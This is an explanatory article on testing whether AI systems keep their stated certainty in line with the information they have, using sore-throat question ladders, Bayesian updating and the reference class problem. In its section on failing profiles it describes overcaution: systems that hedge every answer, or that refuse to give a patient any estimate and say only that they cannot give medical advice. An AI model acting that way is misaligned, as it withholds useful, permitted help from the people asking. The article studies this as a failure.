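# Testing an AI system's calibration as the available information decreases

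## What is a graded-uncertainty probe?

A graded-uncertainty probe tests whether an AI system's reported certainty reflects how much relevant information it has. The tester asks the system a series of linked questions, starting with one for which it has plenty of relevant information and ending with one for which it has very little, and records how much certainty it reports each time. The system does well if it never reports more certainty than its information supports. The systems tested are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that answer questions in ordinary language. They can produce fluent replies even when they have almost no evidence.

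Medicine is an obvious place to run such a test. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, note that people increasingly diagnose themselves, often with symptom checkers or language models, before they see a physician. Someone doing this at home may have no examination findings or test result to type in. A short series about sore throats shows the idea:

1. Which bacterium causes strep throat?
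2. What share of adults with a sore throat have strep throat?
3. A 34-year-old woman has had a sore throat and a fever since yesterday. Her tonsils are swollen, with white patches, and the lymph nodes at the front of her neck are enlarged. A rapid strep test is positive. Does she have strep throat?
4. The same woman has the same symptoms but has had no test. Does she have strep throat?
5. "My throat hurts. Is it strep?"

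The opening question has a textbook answer, *Streptococcus pyogenes* (group A strep), and a good response gives it with near-total certainty.

The share of adults is also a general fact, but it is known less precisely. CDC, the US public health agency, reports expert estimates of 5% to 15%, while *Management of Sore Throat*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that the bacterium is detected in about 10% of adults with a sore throat. So a system should be almost sure that the figure is below 25%, but quite unsure whether it is 8% or 12%.

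The AI should be highly confident, but not certain, that the woman with the positive test has strep throat. CDC accepts a positive rapid test as confirmation, which is sensible for treatment, but the tests are sometimes wrong. *Performance and user-friendliness of the rapid antigen detection tests*, a Scandinavian evaluation in primary care, compared two brands with laboratory cultures. Among patients whose culture showed no group A strep, one brand was correctly negative 86% of the time and the other 98%. The AI should be less confident about a child with a positive test, because children often carry the bacterium harmlessly. According to *Management of Sore Throat*, it causes the symptoms in only two-thirds of children who test positive.

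Without the test, a moderate probability of strep is about right. The woman's symptoms fit strep, so she is more likely to have it than the average adult with a sore throat, but viruses cause most sore throats and can produce some of the same signs.

The last question gives almost no information about the person, not even an age. A good answer uses the general rate and says that strep is unlikely, with perhaps a one in ten chance for an adult and a somewhat higher chance for a child. "No" is a fairly safe answer even with so little information, because most people with a sore throat do not have strep. A yes-or-no answer may be less certain for the untested woman, even though the system has much more information about her. The system must not answer "yes, it sounds like strep" with the confidence that only the test result could justify.

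### The basic terms

A series like this is a *question ladder*, a set of linked questions ordered by how much relevant information the system has for answering them. Each question is a *rung*, and the top rung has the most information. A question's *evidence state* is the set of facts that the system sees with it. In the question about the tested woman, the evidence state is her age, her symptoms and her test result, while in the last question it is only that a throat hurts.

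Five more terms have everyday meanings that are looser than the ones needed here. The numbers in the examples are invented.

- *Confidence* is the probability a system gives that its own answer is correct. It names *Streptococcus pyogenes* and adds that it is 98% sure: its confidence is 98%.
- *Event probability* is the probability a system gives to a stated fact. It puts the chance that the untested woman has strep throat at 40%.
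- *Success rate* is the share of a system's answers that are correct, over many questions or over repeated answers to one question. It gets 83 of 100 questions right: 83%.
- *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a system gives 70% to each of 200 claims, about 140 of them should turn out true.
- *Base rate* is how common a condition is in the relevant group before anything is known of the individual. If 100 of 1,000 adults with sore throats have strep, the base rate is 10%.

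Confidence and event probability are easy to confuse, and doing so can reverse a result. If a system gives strep an event probability of 10% and therefore answers "no", its confidence in that answer is 90%. A tester who records the 10% as confidence will conclude that the system is very unsure when it is quite confident.

Plous observes in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that it makes little sense to ask how well calibrated a single judgment is, and that a reliable assessment of calibration takes hundreds of judgments. If a system gives the woman a 40% chance of strep and she turns out to have it, that one outcome doesn't show whether 40% was a good estimate.

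### Three reasons for being unsure

A system can have good grounds for doubt of quite different sorts.

An AI system may be uncertain because it lacks knowledge. For example, a small model might never have learned how common strep is among adults with sore throats. That figure exists, so better training or checking a reference work would remove the uncertainty.

The question may not contain enough information to answer it. If someone types only "My throat hurts", even an expert doctor can't tell whether they have strep. The doctor would need to ask about other symptoms, examine the throat or run a test.

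Or there may be no fact anyone can obtain that settles the outcome. For example, a doctor could examine both the woman and her flatmate today and still only be able to estimate the probability that the flatmate will come down with the same infection next week.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, give two reasons why no model can be right every time, which are irreducible uncertainty and the limits of the model's information. Those limits can include both gaps in what the model has learned and gaps in what the user has told it. The two kinds of gap are worth distinguishing for a ladder, since removing facts from a question changes only what the user has told the model.

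This is also why a ladder about individual patients benefits from having general questions at the top. A system that reports great uncertainty about "My throat hurts" may be showing good judgement, or it may never have heard of strep throat. But if a system names the bacterium, gives a sound base rate for adults, and then tells the person with the sore throat that strep is 90% likely, ignorance of medicine cannot explain the error. The system knew the base rate and did not use it when it had nothing else to go on.

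With human subjects, experimenters can vary knowledge and facts separately. Hong and colleagues had 86 undergraduates diagnose hypothetical patients with illnesses such as measles, mumps and meningitis. To vary knowledge, they gave some students no reference sheet, let others study one for five minutes beforehand, and let the rest keep it throughout. To vary the facts, they revealed each patient's symptoms in three stages. At each stage, the students chose one of four diagnoses and rated their confidence from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%.

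### Two kinds of ladder

The sore-throat series is a *general-to-individual ladder*. Its question changes from a general fact to a population rate, and then to one person's diagnosis. This format is valuable because it resembles real use, where someone may read about an illness and then ask whether they have it.

The difficulty and type of question change along with the information. The first question on the sore-throat ladder requires a name, the next a percentage, and the rest a judgment about a patient. If a system is less confident about the untested woman than about the bacterium, the reason may not be the missing test, but that the system has learned to hedge whenever a request sounds like one for a diagnosis. Such a system would appear suitably uncertain at the bottom of the ladder while ignoring the evidence, and it would probably hedge just as much about a patient with a conclusive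 test.

An *evidence-removal ladder* repeats the same question about the same case, removing facts at each step. The two rungs about the woman make a very short one. A longer ladder would then remove the white patches and swollen lymph nodes, then the fever, then her age, asking each time whether she has strep throat. Because the question and the patient stay the same, it is much easier to attribute a change in the answer to the missing fact.

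This kind of ladder gives up breadth, since it does not show whether the system knows the general medicine. It is also unlike ordinary use, because few real users present their case in five versions. The rungs are unlikely to be evenly spaced, either. Michael and colleagues warn that it is often unclear how a given piece of context affects a question's difficulty, so adding or removing context may not track difficulty at all. Removing a test result should change the answer a lot, while removing the patient's occupation may not need to change it at all. The usefulness of an evidence-removal ladder therefore depends on how well the tester judges how much each fact should matter.

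A general-to-individual ladder can show that a system is overconfident in conditions close to ordinary use, but a tester needs evidence removal to find out whether the system specifically fails to account for the loss of information.

### What an average can miss

The more common way to test calibration is to ask a system many unrelated questions and compare its average confidence with its success rate. This can miss miscalibration, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. Plous describes a person who is 60% confident on half of a set of judgments and 100% confident on the other half, but is right 80% of the time on both. The person's average confidence and success rate are both 80%, even though they are underconfident on the first half and overconfident on the second.

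Something similar happens with language models. Michael and colleagues asked 11 of them to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and the age already reached, and to state the probability that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supplied the real probabilities. Averaging the results for the 11 models gives a stated confidence of roughly 61% against a success rate of about 53%, a fairly mild case of overconfidence. But on the one-year questions the models reported 34.2% when the real figure was 9.6%, and on the twenty-year questions they reported 80.5% when it was 92.0%. Five of the models were "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for these the two averages came within a point of each other. Even so, overconfidence rose with difficulty in all five. (The rungs here differ mainly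 in how precise the guess has to be, so this is a ladder of difficulty more than one of information.)

Sorting answers by stated confidence, as Plous goes on to recommend, catches this kind of cancelling but can miss other cases. For example, a hypothetical system diagnoses 100 patients, 50 with full notes and 50 with a single symptom each. It is right about 45 of the patients with full notes and 25 of the others, and it always reports 70% confidence. Because it is right 70 times out of 100, it is perfectly calibrated by the definition above, even though its confidence doesn't change with the amount of information. It is underconfident by 20 points on the patients with full notes and overconfident by 20 points on the rest. A tester can see this only by splitting the answers by the amount of information, which a ladder does by design.

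### Oskamp's case study

Psychologists ran a version of this test on people long before language models existed. *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (Oskamp, 1982, reprinted from 1965) starts from the observation, familiar in clinical practice, that psychologists become markedly more confident that they understand a client as they gather more material about the person. Oskamp wanted to know whether their conclusions also become more accurate.

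Oskamp recruited 32 judges: 8 clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and 6 undergraduates. They read about "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old man with a history of what the study termed adolescent maladjustment. The case came in four parts, and after each part the judges answered the same 25 questions. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the judges rated their confidence in each answer from 20% to 100%. Plous explains that Oskamp based the questions on facts from Kidd's life, but that answering them required a clinical judgement of his personality. Oskamp pooled the three groups because they did not differ significantly.

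| What the judges had read | Success rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1: Kidd as a war veteran working in a floral decorating studio | 26% | 33% |
| Part 2: childhood to age 12 | 23% | 39% |
| Part 3: high school and college | 28% | 46% |
| Part 4: army service and later life | 28% | 53% |

The judges' confidence rose by 20 points, but their success rate hardly moved and stayed close to guessing throughout, which suggests that the extra pages did little to help them answer these questions. By the end, more than nine in ten judges were overconfident. A well-calibrated judge would have been about as doubtful after reading all four parts as at the start.

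The earlier questions were nearly impossible and concerned only one man, but *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports the same pattern in three further studies, including one on a task that people could do better than chance. The psychologist Art Markman describes that experiment in *more information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011). People who knew college football well predicted the winners of games from statistics alone, without the names of the teams. They began with six measures of each team's performance and received six more at a time until they had thirty. Their success rate rose from 63% to 67%, while their confidence rose from 68% to 79%. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people do not account for their limited ability to use additional information.

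People can be more confident when they have less information, though. *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants who received only half of the information about a decision had an average confidence of 0.71 on a scale that ends at 1, compared with 0.65 for those who received all of it. The half-informed participants had apparently not considered what might be missing, and when some of them then saw the rest, their confidence fell to 0.67.

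Oskamp's judges and the football experts all started with the least information and received more in stages, and people can't forget on demand what they have read. By the fourth part of the Kidd case, a judge had already answered the same questions three times and may have grown attached to those answers. A tester working with a language model can avoid this by opening a fresh conversation for each evidence state, so that the model responds to each one without having seen the others.

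## How should uncertainty change as information is taken away?

After collecting an answer at each level of information, a tester needs a standard to compare the answers with. A good standard is an ideal reasoner who knows how common a disease is and how often each piece of evidence misleads, and who combines the two without error. A small example can show how such a reasoner would answer.

### A worked example

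The numbers in this example are invented. Ten percent of the patients at a clinic have a certain disease. The clinic's test has a *sensitivity* of 80%, meaning that 80% of the patients with the disease test positive, and a *specificity* of 90%, meaning that 90% of the patients without it test negative. For 1,000 patients, that gives:

| Test result | With the disease | Without it | Total | Probability of disease |
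|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47% |
| Negative | 20 | 810 | 830 | 2.4% |
| Unknown | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

A positive result raises the probability of illness from 10% to 47%. It stays below half because there are nine times as many healthy patients as ill ones, so more healthy patients (90) than ill patients (80) test positive. A negative result lowers the probability to 2.4%.

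Now the tester removes the result from the question. The reasoner knows that 17% of patients test positive and 83% test negative, but not which group this patient belongs to. Averaging the two probabilities in those proportions gives

0.17 × 47% + 0.83 × 2.4% = 8% + 2% = 10%,

which is the base rate again.

### The averaging rule

For any fact, the probability that an ideal reasoner assigns with less information equals the average of the probabilities it would assign with more information, weighted by how likely each one is. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*.

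Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, give an intuitive reason why the next observation should not be expected to change an estimate on average. A reasoner who expected it to raise the estimate would already have raised it. This applies only to the average change. In the example, the reasoner can be 83% sure that the test will lower the probability, but those falls are small (7.6 points) and the rarer rises are large (37 points), so the average change is zero.

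Under the rule, when the tester removes a fact on a ladder, the system's answer should become a weighted average of the answers it would give for each value the fact could have had. If the system puts the chance of disease at 47% after a positive result, 2.4% after a negative one and 60% with no result, at least one of the three must be wrong, because 60% does not lie between the other two. The tester can therefore use the rule to find errors without knowing who has the disease. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used it to show that language models often revise their beliefs in a predictable direction.

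The rule is easy to misapply in two ways. One is to forget that the average covers everyone in the group. If a tester builds ladders only from patients with positive results, the ideal probability will fall each time the tester removes a result. This is correct, because the tester chose patients whose probability the test had raised.

Testers can also go wrong by treating a missing fact and a reported absence as the same thing. "The doctor decided not to test her" is evidence against the disease, since doctors tend to skip tests for patients who seem unlikely to have it. To remove only the test result, the tester has to leave it out without giving a reason.

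### Information reduces uncertainty on average

A simple measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no fact is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the fact is true. It is 0 when the reasoner is certain either way and peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%. It also equals the average squared error of someone who assigns probability p to events that happen with frequency p.

Before the test, the reasoner's uncertainty is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090. The test changes it as follows:

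| Test result | Share of patients | Probability | Uncertainty | Squared change from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 17% | 47% | 0.249 | 0.137 |
| Negative | 83% | 2.4% | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| Weighted average | | 10% | 0.062 | 0.028 |

Uncertainty falls on average from 0.090 to 0.062, a drop of 0.028. The average squared change in the probability is also 0.028. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves that these two averages are equal for any ideal reasoner and any kind of evidence.

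The proof is short. Let p be the probability before a fact arrives and q the probability afterwards. Multiplying out the brackets shows that

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (1 − 2p)(q − p).

The squared change in belief minus the fall in uncertainty equals a fixed number, 1 − 2p, times the change in belief. By the averaging rule, the change in belief averages out to zero, so the squared change equals the fall in uncertainty on average. Since a square is never negative, information cannot increase uncertainty on average.

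Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that the identity is older than their paper. Mertens and Zamir noted a version of it in a 1977 footnote, and Ely, Frankel and Kamenica used it in 2015 to study suspense and surprise. Augenblick and Rabin's contribution was to use it to check whether someone's changing beliefs are rational.

A similar identity holds when uncertainty is measured by entropy, the standard measure in information theory, instead of p(1 − p), as long as the measure of movement changes to match. Gureckis Lab's *A Note About Negative Information* (2021) makes the related point that mutual information, the average amount one thing reveals about another, is never negative.

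### A single fact can increase uncertainty

For the 17% of patients who test positive, uncertainty rises from 0.090 to 0.249. The reasoner was fairly sure before the result that the patient was healthy, and is almost completely unsure after it. This is the correct response to the evidence, so less information means less confidence on average, but not at every step.

The effect can last for several steps. Suppose a patient takes the test three times, the errors are independent, and every result is positive. The probability of disease goes from 10% to 47%, then 88%, then 98%. Uncertainty goes from 0.090 to 0.249, then 0.108, then 0.017, so an ideal system is still more uncertain after two positive results than before any test. If the results were then taken away one at a time, the system would become less sure after each of the first two removals and surer after the third.

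Augenblick and Rabin give a similar example about a politician who will win an election only if he gets through three weeks without a gaffe, with a 50% chance of making one each week. His chance of winning starts at one in eight, then rises to one in four after one week without a gaffe and one in two after the second. All the news is good for him, yet an observer grows more uncertain about the result until the final week settles it.

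An ideal reasoner's average confidence in a yes-or-no answer can rise or stay the same when information arrives, but it cannot fall, because the reasoner could always ignore the new fact and keep the old answer. In the clinic example, "no" is the better answer before the test and after either result, even a positive one (53% to 47%). The reasoner therefore says "no" to everyone and is right for 90% of patients, with or without the test. A tester who recorded only confidence would find the same 90% average in both cases and might conclude that the test was useless, although it had separated a group with a 47% risk from a group with a 2.4% risk. This is a good reason to record the event probability as well.

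In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule, that a reliable system's confidence should rise with each useful hint. They had language models guess a hidden object or city from a growing list of hints, and measured the rise in confidence with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of turns to check whether confidence is higher at the later one. The rule suits their games fairly well because each hint narrows a large set of candidates. They also kept only the games that ended with a correct guess and no other plausible answer, so confidence ought to be high by the end.

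Even in a guessing game, though, a good hint can lower confidence. Suppose a system gives Paris a 60% chance of being the hidden city and 1% to each of 40 others, none of which is a capital. If the next hint is that the city is not a capital, the system has learned a lot, but its highest probability for any city drops from 60% to 2.5%. A test that required confidence to rise at every step would count this as an error.

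Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, avoid this problem with the rule that when the evidence changes, a model's confidence should move in the same direction and by the same amount as its chance of answering correctly. They estimate that chance by having the model answer ten times from each evidence state and counting the correct answers.

This also allows for the model's limits. The ideal reasoner's 47% is the right standard for an event probability, but confidence is about whether the system's own answers are correct, so a model that cannot interpret a blood test should not become more confident when given one.

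### When nothing is known about the person

Once the tester has removed every fact about the patient, the ideal reasoner gives the base rate, which is 10% in the clinic example. A reasoner who says 50% is claiming that the disease is five times as common as it is, even though 50% sounds neutral and p(1 − p) is highest there. Always saying 50% gives an average squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.090 for always saying 10%. A tester should therefore not reward a system simply for sounding as unsure as possible when it has no facts about the patient.

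Uncertainty about the base rate does not change this. Suppose a system thinks the rate is equally likely to be 5%, 10% or 15%. By the averaging rule, the probability for a patient it knows nothing else about is the average, 10%. The system should give a range when someone asks for the population rate, but its uncertainty about that rate is no reason to move an individual's probability towards 50%.

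People often use base rates poorly. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe an experiment in which subjects read descriptions of people and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. Some subjects were told that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. For any description, the odds of "engineer" should have been 5.44 times as high in the first condition. For example, a description that fits both professions equally well should leave the probability at 70% in the first condition and 30% in the second. Both groups of subjects gave essentially the same probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, conclude that people judge by how well an outcome resembles the evidence, and that their intuitive predictions neglect both the prior probability and the reliability of the evidence. A language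 model that made the same mistake could state the base rate correctly on one rung and ignore it on the next.

The choice of base rate is also unclear, because the woman with the sore throat is an adult, a 34-year-old and someone who decided to ask about her throat, and these groups may have different rates.

### What good answers look like

The table below applies these ideas to the sore-throat ladder. The percentages are invented, except for the base rate of about 10% in adults. The invented ones are based on a 40% chance that the woman has strep before any test, and on a rapid test as accurate as the one in the clinic example.

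| Rung | What a good system might say | Missing fact that would change the answer most |
|---|---|---|
| Which bacterium causes strep throat? | "*Streptococcus pyogenes*, also called group A strep." | None |
| What share of adults with a sore throat have it? | "Probably between 5% and 15%. If you need one figure, use 10%." | Whether the figure should cover everyone with a sore throat or only people who see a doctor |
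| Does the woman with the positive test have it? | "Very likely, about 84%. Otherwise, she probably has a virus and the result is misleading." | A throat culture |
| Does she have it, with no test result? | "A virus is a little more likely: about 55%, against 40% for strep and 5% for anything else." | A rapid test, which would move strep to 84% or 13% |
| "My throat hurts. Is it strep?" | "Probably not. A virus is the most likely cause, at about 85%. Strep is about 10% if you're an adult, and higher for a child." | Age and other symptoms, then a rapid test |

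The system is firm about the bacterium, gives a range for the population rate, and gives a weighted list of causes for a person. Its confidence in its yes-or-no answer does not fall steadily as information is taken away. It is 84% confident in "yes" for the tested woman, 60% confident in "no" for the untested woman, and 90% confident in "no" for the adult who gave no details.

Augenblick and Rabin's identity gives a way to choose the entry in the last column. The most useful missing fact is the one that would produce the largest expected squared change in the probability and so remove the most uncertainty on average. For the untested woman, the rapid test would halve uncertainty on average, from 0.240 to 0.120. For an adult at the base rate, the same test would reduce it by 0.028, or just under a third. The woman's occupation would barely change the probability, so a good system has no reason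 to ask for it.

How a system should respond to a missing fact also depends on who can supply it. *ClinAlign* (2026), which proposes principles for answering health questions, divides the questions into three groups: those that already contain enough information, those where a follow-up question would help, and those where only an examination or test will do. The person who wrote "My throat hurts" can give an age and say whether there is a fever, so the system should ask. The untested woman has already described her symptoms, and more conversation cannot replace a throat swab.

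### Four failing profiles

Some systems are equally confident however much information they have. They name the bacterium, diagnose the tested woman and diagnose the untested one, all with 95% confidence. Li and colleagues give an example from a medical exam question about a two-day-old boy with Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave to answering at once instead of seeking more information. With only the boy's history, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had a confidence of 0.96 and got the diagnosis right in two of ten attempts. Adding an abdominal X-ray raised confidence to 0.99 and correct answers to four in ten. With the biopsy as well, confidence was 1.00 and all ten answers were correct. This single case was chosen to illustrate the problem, but it shows how a model can look perfectly calibrated to a tester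 who only gives it complete information.

A system can be well calibrated on average and still have this problem, like the hypothetical system that reported 70% for every patient. Li and colleagues prove that a model can be exactly right about how hard each problem is overall and still have a large error because it ignores changes in the evidence.

Another system fails by hedging every answer. It says that the patient "may have strep, but it is difficult to be certain", and it is just as doubtful about which bacterium causes strep throat. Its confidence is lower than the previous system's, but just as unresponsive to evidence. It can do well on the rungs where doubt is appropriate, so the tester needs some settled facts on the top rungs to detect the failure. Its caution is useless to a user because every answer comes with the same warning.

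Real models can be too cautious and still adjust their confidence to the evidence. Before any special training, two of the four models that Li and colleagues tested, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, were underconfident on all three datasets. But Kimi's confidence tended to rise when extra evidence made it more successful, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.43, whereas a system that hedged equally on everything would have shown no such relationship.

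A third type of failing system becomes more confident as the prompt gets longer. This is harder to detect because removing facts also shortens the prompt, so on an ordinary evidence-removal ladder the system seems to be responding to the lost information when it is responding to the shorter prompt. To tell the two apart, the tester can add a *placebo fact*, a statement that lengthens the prompt but gives no information about the answer. *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes the ideal response to irrelevant context as little or no increase in confidence.

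In their guessing games, Zhang and colleagues replaced a real hint with an empty one, an exchange in which the model learned only that the hint was valid. One of their measures of confidence is the probability the model gives to "True" when shown its own answer. In the city game, the empty hint raised this probability by about 12 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 15 points for Qwen2.5 72B. The other two models showed no significant rise, and in twenty questions the probability fell by about 4 points on average. So empty text makes some models more confident, but not consistently.

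Other evidence is mixed as well. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that a model gave the same reasoning lower confidence, on average, in a baseline prompt than in prompts with different context. *GreekMMLU* (2026), which uses exam questions in Greek, reports no meaningful correlation between question length and a model's confidence. That is reassuring about length in general, but it compares different questions, and a longer question does not necessarily contain more helpful information. Adding words to the same question is a more direct test.

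A subtler version of this failure is for confidence to rise with the number of relevant facts, even when they are not enough to answer the question. Li and colleagues tested models on questions that require three linked paragraphs, such as who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia. Every version of the test showed three paragraphs, except one that gave the question alone. Unhelpful paragraphs filled any gaps, so length could not explain the differences between the three-paragraph versions. With the first two links but not the last, the model's average confidence was 0.71, while its success rate was 0.06. A placebo fact would not reveal this error, so the tester has to remove the decisive fact and leave the other relevant ones in place.

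The last failing system answers general questions well but refuses once the question concerns a particular person. It says that about 10% of adults with a sore throat have strep, but tells both the woman with the positive test and the person who typed "My throat hurts" that it cannot give medical advice. Because it gives the same answer whether it has a test result or no details, a tester can't learn from those answers how it weighs evidence. It also withholds an estimate it has just given, since 10% is reasonable for an adult with a sore throat and no other details.

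A system can give a probability and also send someone to a doctor, which is often the right advice. When the urgency depends on details the user has not given, *ClinAlign* recommends asking targeted questions and explaining which warning signs would call for urgent care. This is much more helpful to someone with a sore throat than a refusal. It is best for testers to record a refusal separately, because counting it as 0% or 50% would credit the system with an estimate it never made.

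## What is the right probability for one patient?

The worked examples gave the ideal reasoner the base rate, but for a real patient, someone has to choose one. The woman with the sore throat belongs to several groups that may have different rates, and her notes don't show which group to use.

The choice can change a patient's treatment. In one case from *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* (Cai, Ebell and colleagues, 2022), a 35-year-old woman who fell ill a day earlier has a cough and chills but no fever or muscle aches. Her chance of having influenza is 5% if 10% of the people in her community with similar illnesses have it, and 15% if 30% do. A positive home test raises the 5% to 42% and the 15% to 71%. The clinicians in the study became more likely than not to start treatment over the phone at about 59%. So after a positive test, the same symptoms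 would probably get her treatment over the phone at the height of the flu season and an office appointment at other times.

### The reference class problem

A *reference class* is a group whose rate of an outcome is used as the probability of that outcome for one of its members. Everyone belongs to many such groups. The *reference class problem* is that these groups have different rates, and the data alone do not determine which rate to use.

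*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) uses the example of Sam, whose insurer wants to know the risk that he will die in the next 12 months. The insurer can find people who match Sam in age, sex, smoking, diet, drinking and exercise, and use their death rate. But that rate depends on which characteristics the insurer picked, and it ignores everything else the insurer knows about Sam. Adding more characteristics does not solve this, because the group shrinks until only Sam is left. Dawid sees little reason to expect the rate to stabilize before then.

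Sometimes neither of two groups is more specific than the other. In another of Dawid's examples, a student called Karl is taking a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the rate at which he fails other exams, or the rate at which other students fail statistics. Both rates are relevant, but they can be far apart, for example if Karl fails 10% of his exams and 50% of all students fail statistics (invented figures). A doctor has the same difficulty with a patient who has never had strep throat but lives in a town with an outbreak.

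Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, argues that there is no unique way to distribute risk among the people in a population. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people will fall ill. One method gives everyone a 10% risk, and another uses a blood test to give half of them a 5% risk and the other half 15%. Both methods can be right about every group they define, even though they give each person different risks.

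Models that use the same facts can still give different probabilities for the same patient. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that an ovarian tumour was cancerous, always from the same six facts, such as the patient's age and the size of the tumour. They varied the type of statistical model, how they defined measurements and filled in missing values, and the hospital that supplied the training data. For each of the 594 combinations, they trained a model on each of 100 random samples of patients. They then used all 59,400 models to assess the same 100 women.

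With 10,000 patients in each training sample, the middle 95% of the estimates for a given woman spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points in one case. When only the training sample varied, the average span was 4 points. These models were good by the usual standards. Given one woman with cancer and one without, they ranked the woman with cancer higher about 92% of the time. The large training samples were synthetic, and 37% of the tumours were cancerous, so the spans would be narrower for a rarer disease. A tester who treats one such model's output as the right answer could mark a system wrong for giving a figure that another good model would have given.

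### Do individual probabilities exist?

There is a long-running disagreement about what a probability for one patient describes.

On the frequency view, probability is a property of groups. "She has a 40% chance of strep" means that 40% of patients like her have it, and the figure applies to her only if she matches them in every relevant way. Dawid considers this condition hard to meet for real people.

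On the personal view, a probability is a degree of belief, which a person can express as the odds they would bet at. It can apply to a single patient without reference to a group, but two careful people may give different figures. Group rates still matter. Dawid explains a result by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti about people who have no reason to distinguish between the members of a large group. If they learn the group's long-run rate, they should use it as their probability for each member until they learn something that sets one member apart.

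The philosopher Karl Popper defended a third view, that a single case can have a real tendency, or *propensity*, to turn out a certain way, much as arsenic has a tendency to kill whoever eats it. If so, each patient would have a true probability. However, Dawid finds little guidance in this view on how to discover that probability, except by counting similar cases. He concludes that objective individual risks do not exist, and Barreñada and colleagues agree.

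Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem, usually treated as a weakness of the frequency view, also affects rival views in some form, at least those informative enough to guide decisions. He proposes that all probabilities are conditional, so the woman has no single probability of strep, only a probability given certain facts. This removes the puzzle of which figure is the real one, but he concedes that people still have to decide which facts to use. Devanesan (2023) makes the same point about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. Jonathan Fuller holds that doctors should interpret probabilities as degrees of belief about individual cases, and Devanesan replies that this misses the real problem, which is deciding which objective considerations should count.

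A ladder avoids much of this difficulty because the tester decides which facts the system sees. The right event probability on each rung is the one that fits the facts shown there. For the untested woman it might be 40%, and for an adult who has mentioned only a sore throat it is about 10%, even if the two are the same person. Neither figure is a rough estimate of a hidden true probability. Dawid makes the same point with two weather forecasters. One uses only past rainfall and the other also uses temperature and wind, but both are right about the long-run frequencies.

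The tester still has to specify the setting, because the right probability for "My throat hurts" depends on whether the message comes from a typical adult at a clinic or from a school nurse's office. Adding "an adult visiting a family doctor in the United States" to every version of the message gives the tester and the system the same group of patients to consider. It also makes the version with the least information less like a real message, so a tester may prefer to leave the phrase out and accept any answer within a range.

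### Why one outcome cannot refute a stated 30%

If a system gives the woman a 30% chance of strep and she turns out to have it, she may be one of the three in ten such patients who would have strep if the estimate were right. A single outcome can disprove only an estimate of 0% or 100%.

One of Dawid's examples is President Obama's description of the evidence that Osama bin Laden was in the compound American troops raided in 2011. In an interview, Obama called it "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden was there, but that does not show that 55% was too low.

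Uncertainty about an outcome is also easy to confuse with uncertainty about its probability. Dawid criticises a 2007 paper on predicting violence that used a card game to illustrate individual risk. The player wins unless the card is a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75%. For a single deal, the paper gave a "95% confidence interval" of 12% to 99%. Dawid considers this a mistake, because a single deal can only be a win or a loss, and the chance of winning is still exactly 75%. Similarly, a system with good grounds for 40% should not widen it to "5% to 95%" just because nobody knows yet whether this patient is ill. A range makes sense when the probability itself is in doubt, as it was for the ovarian tumours.

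One patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether the predicted probability was right, so testers check calibration over groups of patients. According to Dawid, this does not require believing that each patient has a true probability, because testers compare the predictions with what happened.

### Errors that cancel across groups

A system can be calibrated overall because errors in opposite directions cancel, as they did for the hypothetical system that always reported 70% confidence. Errors can cancel between groups of patients as well as between rungs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system gives every patient with a sore throat a 20% chance of strep.

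| Group | Patients | Patients with strep | Stated probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 100 | 30 | 20% | 10 points too low |
| Adults | 100 | 10 | 20% | 10 points too high |
| Everyone | 200 | 40 | 20% | None |

The system is perfectly calibrated overall, and the tester has to split the patients by age to see the errors.

Checking one characteristic at a time may not be enough either. Suppose the system again gives everyone 20%, and the tester has four groups of 100 patients. Strep is present in 30 of the children seen in winter, 10 of the children seen in summer, 10 of the adults seen in winter and 30 of the adults seen in summer. The system's 20% is right on average for children, adults, winter patients and summer patients, but it is off by 10 points for each of the four groups.

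Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced a stricter standard called *multicalibration*. The tester starts with a collection of groups, which may overlap. The collection could include every group that a combination of four characteristics can define. A system is multicalibrated if, for every probability it gives in every group, the event happens at that rate, within a small margin, to the people who received that probability. For example, the event should happen to about 20% of the people in each group who received a probability of 20%.

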